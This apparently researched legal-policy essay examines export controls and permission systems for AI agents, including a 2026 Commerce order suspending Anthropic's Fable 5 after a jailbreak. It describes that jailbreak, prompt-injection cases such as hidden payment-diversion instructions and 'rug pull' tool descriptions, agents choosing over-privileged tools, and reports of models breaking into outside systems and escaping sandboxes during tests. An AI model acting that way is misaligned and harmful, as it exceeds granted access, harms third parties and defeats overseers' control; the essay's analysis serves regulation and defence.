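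But court cases are a biased sample. Prosecutors prefer defendants who have left incriminating letters and emails, so the cases reveal little about careful companies. Nor do they include companies that abandon a lawful sale because they cannot classify their product, or that misclassify a product without anyone noticing. The cases are therefore better evidence of how the rules can fail than of how often they fail.

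Advance rulings also work best for products that stay the same. The rifle scope, the sensor and the phase shifters had model numbers, and a ruling on any of them could remain useful for years. AI agents change much faster. If a provider replaces an agent's model every month and a ruling takes 45 days, the model will have changed before the ruling arrives.

Officials could avoid this by ruling on an agent's limits instead of its versions. For example, they could rule that a utility's agent is not subject to control as long as a separate device blocks every command to a breaker, whichever model the agent uses. The ruling would stay valid until someone changed the device. Officials could do this much more easily under a rule based on permissions than under one based on design, because a new model may be designed for a new purpose.

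### What the cases mean for an agent rule

A single body should interpret any rule on agents. The phase shifters had one status at Commerce and another at the Defense Department for nearly three years before Chitron exported them, and Aeroflex paid $8 million after apparently relying on the wrong department. An agent could face the same problem if an energy regulator considers it ordinary grid software and a defence ministry considers it military technology. Consultation between the regulator and the ministry is useful, but the company needs one classification that binds both.

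The body should also rule before the conduct that its ruling will be used to punish. After Wu's case, prosecutors cannot treat a later official ruling as conclusive on an element of the crime. They would have to prove to a jury what class the agent was in on the day of the offence, which requires a record of the agent from that day. The control panel in Lachman's case was a physical object, and its spare controllers were evidence of its design years after it left the country. An agent's past settings may leave no such evidence, so the law would have to require dated records of the model, harness, instructions and permissions.

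Some triggers would be much easier to prove from such records than others. An engineer can look up whether a credential allowed an agent to open a breaker without approval, just as with the converters' temperature range. Whether somebody designed the agent for that purpose is harder to establish and, as with the phase shifters, may depend on old emails and sales figures. The sample rule's second test, whether people "normally follow the agent's output without making their own assessment", would also be hard to prove. Drafters could make it measurable by setting a figure, such as operators accepting 95 per cent of recommendations within ten seconds. But operators who check properly may also accept nearly everything from an excellent agent, and a company could avoid the rule by making operators wait eleven seconds.

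The hardest question for a deployer is what it must have known. Pulungan's retailer refused to export the scope but didn't explain why, so the refusal did not prove that he knew about the licence requirement. Chitron's suppliers named the State Department and the category on the Munitions List, which was enough to put the company on notice. A provider could give a similarly specific warning in the agent's settings before an administrator switches a credential from read-only to write, stating that the change would place the agent in a controlled class and naming the office that issues the licence. An administrator who then made the change could hardly claim ignorance. A message saying only that the feature was "not available in your region" would be very weak evidence that the administrator knew a licence was required.

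The provider can give that warning only if it knows what the credential controls. A general-purpose harness may show the administrator a connector labelled "operations database", with no indication that writing to the database opens breakers. The utility knows this but the provider may not, so in such a case the utility would have to have the duty to find out the agent's class.

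## Can the law reach access to a hosted model? The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Every product in those cases, from the rifle scope to the diskette, was an object that somebody could ship. A hosted AI model stays on its provider's servers, and customers only send it text and receive text back. In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop foreigners from using two hosted models. The restrictions ended within three weeks, which removed the main reason to sue over them, so the extent of the government's power is still unsettled.

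### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests for help with hacking and stop the model from answering.

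Researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main demand, that Anthropic apply for a licence before the export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

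A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Opposition grew quickly. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions by Sunday. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), with twelve questions about his legal authority and evidence. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for litigators, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. Legion claimed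 that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June by dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted. Lutnick eased restrictions first on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

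On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

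Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned. There was apparently no ruling on the government's authority. The threat of restrictions remained after the order ended. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). He was describing what might happen to companies that did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

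### The powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from BIS telling a company that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

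The letter cited two sources of authority. One was 15 CFR 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce could use this rule without putting the models on a control list. But the rule concerns specific countries, while the order covered a Canadian programmer and would have covered a Japanese hospital. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

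Commerce can reasonably answer that the holder of an online account may be anybody, whereas a shipment of chips has a delivery address. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Toronto through a front company, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably determine users' nationalities. A ban on Russian accounts alone would therefore have stopped very few spies. This argument supports a broad restriction on unverified users, but it is less convincing for a German engineer at Anthropic, whose identity the company knew. Lutnick exempted such employees from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks.

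The other authority was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process set out in the statute's next paragraph before treating the models as an emerging technology. Kessler described how BIS issues "is informed" letters, but that does not answer the members' question, which was about section 4817.

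It is also unclear which item the order controlled. Under the EAR, "technology" is information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as controllable, but not a model as such. The weights are the easiest part to fit into the definition. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

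### Whether a reply to a prompt is a release

Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce needs an export. Consider three foreigners who wanted to use Fable 5 on 12 June:

- a French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco, who can open the weights;
- a French student in Boston, who uses the chat website;
- a Canadian programmer in Canada, who sends requests through the API.

The engineer is the simplest case. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to the weights is probably a release. If the weights are controlled, giving the engineer access to them is therefore probably an export to France.

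The student sees much less. She sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't see the model's weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. It also said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. On that reading, the student could use Fable 5 all year without Anthropic releasing the technology behind it.

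For the programmer in Canada, Commerce does not need the deemed-export rule, because sending an item out of the country is an ordinary export. But only the model's answers leave the country. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. On this view, cloud computing is a service and not an item that the EAR control. Mayer Brown points out that the opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter, and that companies had relied on them for years. China's draft list has an express rule to the same effect for hosted large models.

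The deemed-export rule's treatment of *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, also counts against the government. The rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A foreigner in Boston may therefore receive a complete working program without a deemed export, whereas the student receives no part of Fable 5. This comparison does not help the programmer in Canada, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

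A weaker argument for Anthropic is that the EAR excludes published software. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might rely on this exclusion, since so many people could use Fable 5. But Anthropic could hardly argue both that its users never receive the model and that it has published the model to them.

Critics of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had this power, so it is some evidence against Commerce's position. But legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and passage by one chamber does not change the law.

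The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. They rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which extends to transactions as well as exports. However, Congress has barred the use of that act against "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Commerce could cite the sanctions to show that the government sometimes regulates online services, but they do not show that the EAR cover such services.

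### The government's best case

The policy argument for the order is stronger than the legal one. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a power company needs working exploits, and a hosted model can write them without the service ever having Fable 5's weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If export law protects only the weights, foreign intelligence services remain free to use the capabilities that make the weights worth protecting.

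The government could also rely on Anthropic's own account of the models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who defeated all of them would have roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. Officials who had just seen one bypass could not know how many others existed. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice in that position, because it stops the exports first and leaves the technical dispute for later. The delay hurts customers but is reversible, while the damage from an attacker using a new exploit may not be.

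Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed nothing unusual. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

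Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces these arguments to a disagreement over when officials can restrict a model. They can do so only when it gives an adversary something new (the incremental approach), or whenever it has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available (the capability approach). Anthropic's tests are good evidence under the incremental approach. They matter much less under the capability approach, because the danger is the model behind the safeguards rather than the few bugs in Amazon's report. A complete bypass of GPT-5.5 would presumably not give anyone the skills of Mythos 5.

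But the capability approach requires a standard that also applies to other companies, and Commerce published neither such a standard nor any evidence of its own. Kessler said the decision followed the government's evaluation of the risks and directed questions about the analysis to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This makes the June decision hard to defend from the public record, though it may still have been reasonable, since officials may have known about other threats.

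Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is Commerce's best link between the policy argument and the law. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that access is equivalent to release if it lets a user build a near copy of the model. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group would distil Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

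The distillation argument is stronger for some users than for others. Suppose that distilling a useful skill takes a million prompts. A lawyer who sends 50 a day would need about 55 years, but a thousand coordinated accounts sending 50 each would need 20 days. A limit on each user would not stop a determined group, which supports the government's preference for a broad restriction. Even so, most of the people the order cut off would never have distilled anything. BIS's 2016 statement on potential access and the treatment of object code both count against the argument. Distillation is a good reason to change the regulations, but Commerce would have trouble fitting it into the existing ones.

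### Controlled information in the answers

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, suggests a way around the problem of release. A model's answer can itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The student plainly receives that answer, even though she never receives the model.

Researchers had made a similar argument before the order. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law covers controlled information whether a human engineer or an AI model produces it. A missile guidance design is as useful to a foreign army from a chat window as from a leaked file. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, worked with an expert who had analysed products for the State Department's export rulings to test public models from four leading American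 developers. They asked straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several Munitions List categories. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category.

The test was a proof of concept. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, and nobody built the items to check whether the instructions worked. Still, the test gives Rozenshtein's theory some empirical support.

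If the theory is right, the provider of a hosted model is probably the exporter, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to apply, while the foreign user only receives the answer. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a user's deception would not automatically excuse the provider. The exclusion for published information would not always protect the provider either, because a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published, and it sends each answer to one person rather than to the public.

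The theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick wrote. A recipe or a corrected contract from Fable 5 is not information about controlled equipment. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular outputs, and that he named no controlled items that the outputs would help make. Until someone requests an answer, access to it is also only potential. The "required" test, which BIS illustrated with the 400 MHz product, narrows the theory further, so a general lesson on radar would not count.

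Rozenshtein recognizes that Commerce would need a preventive justification for going further. If Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop controlled answers, blocking foreigners altogether may be the only way to keep those answers from them. But the Law Reform Institute's results suggest that this reasoning would apply to every leading developer. None can classify each answer as it is written, since the classification may depend on the user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. Applying the preventive argument consistently would shut foreigners out of most advanced American models because a small proportion of the models' answers are controlled.

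### Analysis: an order based on permissions

The June order depended on the names of two models and the nationality of their users. It did not depend on what anybody used the models for. A Canadian fixing legal software needed a licence, but an American planning a cyberattack did not, although the shutdown affected both. Commerce could instead have based its order on permissions:

> Anthropic must obtain a licence before it lets a foreign person connect Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a tool that can run programs on, or send commands to, computers outside an isolated test environment.

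No court or agency has considered such an order, so its legal prospects are a matter of inference from the same rules.

A control based on granted permissions would be weaker on the question of release, because a model's answer at least gives the user some information, whereas a permission only lets an agent do something later. If potential access to technology is not a release, it is hard to see how switching on a tool could be one. The encryption rules avoid this problem by listing the activation key as a separate item. Commerce would need a similar entry for agents before it could treat permission to use a tool as an export.

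Software that the customer receives is an exception. If Anthropic sends a harness to a bank in Brazil, a program leaves the country, so Commerce can regulate it as an ordinary export unless it is already published. But a connector that runs on Anthropic's servers raises the same problem as the hosted model.

The permission order would fit the military-intelligence rule better because that rule is about end uses. A request to connect Fable 5 to a scanner for foreign military networks is much better evidence of a dangerous use than a user's Canadian citizenship. A worldwide requirement would still be hard to justify, but officials could cite what the tool does as well as who might hold the account.

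The practical effect would also have been smaller. Anthropic could have complied by disabling the affected tools for everybody, without checking nationality. Legion's programmers could have kept using Fable 5 to write and review code, and hundreds of millions of people could have kept using the chat assistant.

However, a permission order would probably not have covered the behaviour that alarmed the government. Fable 5 needed only to read code and reply. A user can paste code into a chat window, copy out an exploit and run it elsewhere, without giving the model permission to access another computer. Customers who use the API can also supply their own harness, so Anthropic may never learn which tools are connected. A permission order would cover only the tools that Anthropic controls, but a foreign intelligence service would use its own.

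The eventual remedy in June restricted the service. Anthropic added a classifier between the user and the model, and made promises about monitoring and future releases. The classifier is closer to a limit on permissions than to a change in capability, because the underlying model can presumably still do what the classifier blocks. Unlike a tool permission, though, it limits which requests the model will answer, so it also works on a chat assistant with no tools.

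### The November rule on remote access to chips

Five months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found a firmer legal basis for regulating a different kind of remote access. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing such arrangements from defeating the controls on physical shipments.

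The rule, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer covered chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing power is significant if the chips' combined total processing performance, a measure based on how fast they calculate, exceeds 12 million. It takes 750 chips rated at 16,000 each, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, to reach that threshold.

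Suppose an American supplier ships 2,000 such chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The supplier needs a licence. The export is the physical shipment to Malaysia, and the remote access matters only as the end use of the chips. BIS therefore avoids the dispute about release that Lutnick's order provoked, because it does not have to argue that the Chinese company receives an export each time it logs in.

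The rule can also require a licence for a transfer after delivery, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. This could apply if the data centre first rents the chips to Malaysian universities and later transfers them to a use that serves the Chinese company above the threshold. The legal position of the same chips therefore depends on whom they serve. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS still has power over these services through hardware, because the operators will want to buy more of it.

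A similar rule for AI models could apply when a provider copies weights to a data centre abroad. Sending the file is a much clearer export than answering a prompt, and Commerce could make the licence depend on who will use the model there or which tools its agents may connect to. But the November rule also formally removed the entry for model weights from the control list, so Commerce would need another way to control them. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for newly controlled items, with published technical parameters that every developer could check. Even this entry would not cover a foreigner's use of a model hosted in Virginia, because neither the chips nor the weights leave the country.

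## Do granted permissions stay as granted, and can they be measured?

Any rule that ties a licence to an agent's tools assumes that officials can list the agent's permissions, compare them with another agent's and rely on the agent to stay within them. Security engineers have made good progress on listing permissions. Comparing them is harder, because the same permission can be trivial in one setting and dangerous in another. The assumption that agents will stay within their permissions became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

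### How engineers express a permission

The simplest form of permission is a list of tools the model may use, with the harness refusing calls to any others. As the GitHub connector example showed, such a list is too coarse by itself, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which developers have to limit access. For the utility's agent in deployment (c), these levels would cover which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which breaker the command targets, how much data goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent gets.

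Credentials can add a time limit to permissions. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes a new credential for each task, which expires when the task ends. One credential might let an agent read three named database tables for ten minutes. The credential works only with a secret key that the harness holds, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

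A legal class based on these credentials would be even less stable than one based on an administrator's settings. The task template in Silverlock's design is more stable. A person states once in the template what a type of task may use, and each run copies it. A utility that runs 10,000 inspections a day from one template would have only that template to classify.

A third mechanism is the approval prompt, where the harness pauses until a person consents. Silverlock would reserve these prompts for exceptional decisions, because people who must approve every step get tired and start clicking by reflex. This fatigue further weakens the exemption for approved changes in the earlier sample rule.

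Many teams also write limits into the prompt, such as an instruction never to touch live systems. Silverlock does not count these as enforcement, because an attacker can plant contrary instructions in text the agent reads, and the model may ignore the limits even without an attack. The harness and the network have to block the action. A statute should probably likewise treat an agent as having write access unless something other than the model prevents it from writing.

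### AgentBound's vocabulary

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, each set of tools comes from a program called a server, which often runs on the user's computer with all the user's privileges. A server for looking up maps may therefore be able to read private files. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes each server declare the access it needs and blocks everything else.

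They first needed a standard vocabulary of permissions. They extracted 16 uses of agents, such as tutoring, email filtering and robotics, from 11 papers on agent applications. They then broke each use into technical actions and matched every action to the nearest permission in Android, the phone operating system. Fetching a web page, for example, matched Android's internet permission. Since most of these servers run on desktop computers, they compared the resulting list with the consent system in Apple's macOS. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged near-duplicates, such as precise and approximate location. They also added three things that desktop programs need: the clipboard, control of other running programs, and environment variables, which are settings where software often keeps its passwords.

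The finished vocabulary has 18 entries in five groups, covering files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few others. Bühler and colleagues call the entries "capabilities", as is common in computer security, but each is a permission to use a resource, not a model's skill.

A server's developer lists the entries the server needs in a short file called a manifest and describes them in plain English. The user then narrows each entry when the agent runs. For example, an agent writing documentation for a software project might use two servers, one for files and one for web pages.

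| Server | Entry in the manifest | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read files | Reading the project's code folder |
| Files | Write files | Writing to one README file |
| Web pages | Outgoing network access | Connecting to one documentation website |

AgentBound runs each server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The server can access only the folders and network addresses approved in its manifest, and AgentBound stops the run if the agent requests anything else. An attacker might plant an instruction to erase the code and send copies to an outside website. The model may well obey, but both steps fail because the code folder is read-only and the website is not on the approved list.

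If a tool's manifest is incomplete, the tool breaks instead of having hidden access. The manifest therefore matches the tool's real access even when the model misbehaves, which is close to what a legal trigger needs.

### AgentBound's test results

Bühler and colleagues could use 296 of the 300 most popular MCP servers. They had AI models write a manifest for each from its code, with one model writing five drafts and a stronger one merging them. The work cost $99.25, including a comparison run with Android's full permission list.

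They then sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and reported that 80.9 per cent were correct without changes. That figure appears to be based on only 21 developers, since the published percentages imply that 17 accepted their manifest and 4 rejected it. About three quarters of the developers never replied, and a few replies were still under discussion.

A manual check is better evidence. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand and compared them with the automatic ones. They agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4 per cent, and were identical for 28 servers. Most of these matches were easy to get, though, because an entry left blank in both manifests counts as a match, and hardly any server uses a camera or Bluetooth. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the automatic manifest left out a permission that the researcher had included. A regulator that relied on such manifests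 without enforcement would therefore tend to underestimate access.

The security tests used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. According to the researchers' case-by-case account, AgentBound stopped eight, partly stopped one that combined several attacks, and failed to stop five. It also stopped a server of the researchers' own that tried to steal login keys. AgentBound added less than a thousandth of a second per operation and a few tenths of a second at start-up, so delay is a weak argument against enforcement.

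The failures all involved misuse of permissions the agent already had. In one case, a server that provides the time contained hidden instructions for the agent to send cryptocurrency payments to another address. The agent was allowed to make payments, and it used no file or website outside its permissions. AgentBound cannot distinguish a proper payment from a diverted one. The utility has the same problem, because an agent with permission to operate breakers can operate the wrong one.

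The permission vocabulary is also a poor measure of danger. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1 per cent of the manifests. A homework assistant needs it to look up an article, and the utility's agent might need it to send a command to a substation. Only the approved address distinguishes the two uses, so somebody who knows the site still has to rank the permissions.

### Permissions that agents have but do not need

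Most accounts hold far more access than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. These figures cover ordinary accounts and scripts, but companies set up agents on the same systems. A law that counted every granted permission would therefore cover many agents that never use their dangerous permissions.

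That may still be the right way to count, because agents do use access they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the whole job. For a question about today's meetings, for example, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the user's entire workspace. The researchers also made the low-privilege tools sometimes fail with temporary faults, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent picked a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

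The rate ranged from under 10 per cent of tasks for three models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, to 64.9 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B. Six of the 11 models exceeded 30 per cent. Failures made the use of high-privilege tools much more common. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. Several models had some of their highest rates on infrastructure tasks, which is a concern for the utility.

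None of these agents broke a rule, since every tool they used was on their list of permitted tools. The result supports removing permissions that a task does not need, and gives regulators a number to compare. But other benchmarks measure different things from what Yang and colleagues measured. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), one tests misuse of privileges under attack, another tests how much access a defence leaves open, and a third tests whether a model can write a minimal set of permissions for a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria for judging a permission system, and calls for tests that count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

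### Access that grows after deployment

Permissions tend to widen because refusals cause complaints. Silverlock notes that the people who set permissions may grant too much to avoid support requests. Suppose the utility's agent starts with read access to sensor data. In March an engineer lets it adjust alarm levels because it keeps asking, and in June another lets it restart a frozen controller. By December it can shut down a substation, although nobody decided that it should be able to.

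Silverlock's remedy is a periodic review that compares each template with the records of real runs. Permissions that many successful runs never used are candidates for removal, and those whose absence caused failures are candidates for addition. A person approves each change, which applies only to later tasks. Additions need more care than removals because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. The natural legal rule would require a new classification whenever a template is widened, but not when it is narrowed.

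Tools can change too. In what security researchers call a "rug pull", an MCP server behaves well until users trust it, then changes its own description to include harmful instructions, while its list of permissions stays the same. AgentBound blocked the rug pull in its tests because the new instructions called for files outside the granted permissions, but it would not have blocked a change that stayed within them.

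### Harmless permissions in combination

A hospital's booking assistant might have permission to read patients' records, to see who needs a longer appointment, and to email anyone, to confirm bookings. Together, these permissions let it email a patient's HIV diagnosis to a stranger, and one incoming message with hidden instructions may be enough to make it do so. With access only to the records, it could learn the diagnosis but not send it, and with only email, it could send a rude message but not look up the diagnosis.

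Putting every such pair in a controlled class would not work. Bühler and colleagues found that 74.1 per cent of the servers' manifests included reading files and 83.1 per cent included outgoing network access, so at least 57 per cent included both. Nearly all of these servers are presumably ordinary tools.

Silverlock would make permissions depend on what the agent has already done. The design's "Trust Ratchet" removes permissions once a task touches protected data and doesn't restore them until a new task begins. In Silverlock's example, a finance department's agent collects a report from a payment company every night, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for staff. When the agent reads the ledgers, the ratchet closes the agent's connections to the payment company and to outside support before the data arrives, but leaves the staff channel open. The hospital could similarly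 limit its assistant to fixed confirmation messages after the assistant has opened a record.

A flat list of permissions cannot express this, because it would have the same two entries with or without the ratchet. A statute could instead name the combination, for example an agent that can send free text outside the hospital after reading a patient's record in the same task. Silverlock acknowledges that the ratchet does not make the remaining channel safe, since a summary for staff can still contain something it should not.

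Dividing the two permissions between two agents does not help much if they share a folder. The records agent writes a note there, and the email agent reads it and sends it on. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses, at the design stage, how permissions held by different agents may combine across a company's departments. The analysis can show where the company needs an approval step or a redesign.

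### Agents that borrow another agent's access

An agent can also ask another agent to act for it. Suppose the utility has a reporting agent with read-only access and a maintenance agent that can open breakers. The reporting agent detects an overheated line and asks the maintenance agent to disconnect it. If the maintenance agent accepts requests from any other agent, the read-only agent can in effect open breakers.

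The law could count the reporting agent's permissions in two ways. The first is to include everything it can reach through other agents, which gives the union of the two agents' permissions. This is cautious, but in a company where all the agents can message each other, every agent would be counted as having the permissions of all the others, and even the agent that handles the canteen menu would need a licence. The second is to allow an action only if everyone in the chain has the authority to take it, which gives the intersection. The maintenance agent would then refuse the request, because the reporting agent may only read.

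The intersection is a much better rule for classification because each agent's class would depend only on its own grants. But it requires the maintenance agent's tools to know who made the original request. Existing login standards can record the earlier links in a chain, but Silverlock says that they handle one handover better than many, and that information about who a request is for can be lost along the way. Until companies can keep track of that information, a regulator would have reason to fall back on the union for agents connected to dangerous equipment.

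### Access that nobody granted

Models can also gain access that nobody granted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during an evaluation, and described it as a significant security incident. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the company found three incidents, each affecting a different outside organisation. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest was in April.

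Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Two of them said they had not noticed anything. For about three months, then, nobody knew that a model had gone beyond its intended access. If a regulator had asked in June for a list of the models' permissions, Anthropic would have unknowingly supplied a wrong one.

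Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but that doesn't measure how often such incidents happen when agents do real work. The models were doing a hacking exercise with a fictional target. They had their usual safety training, but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its released products. The test environments should also have been sealed off from the internet, so both people and the models had made mistakes. The problem remains for a rule that relies on the list, because the list was wrong whoever was at fault.

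Later reports suggest that the problem is wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that in August a British government evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The investigation does not itself establish that agents exceeded their access, and without the total number of runs the figure cannot show how often they do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

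### The published rates

Anthropic has since published figures that can be compared between models. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment) and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

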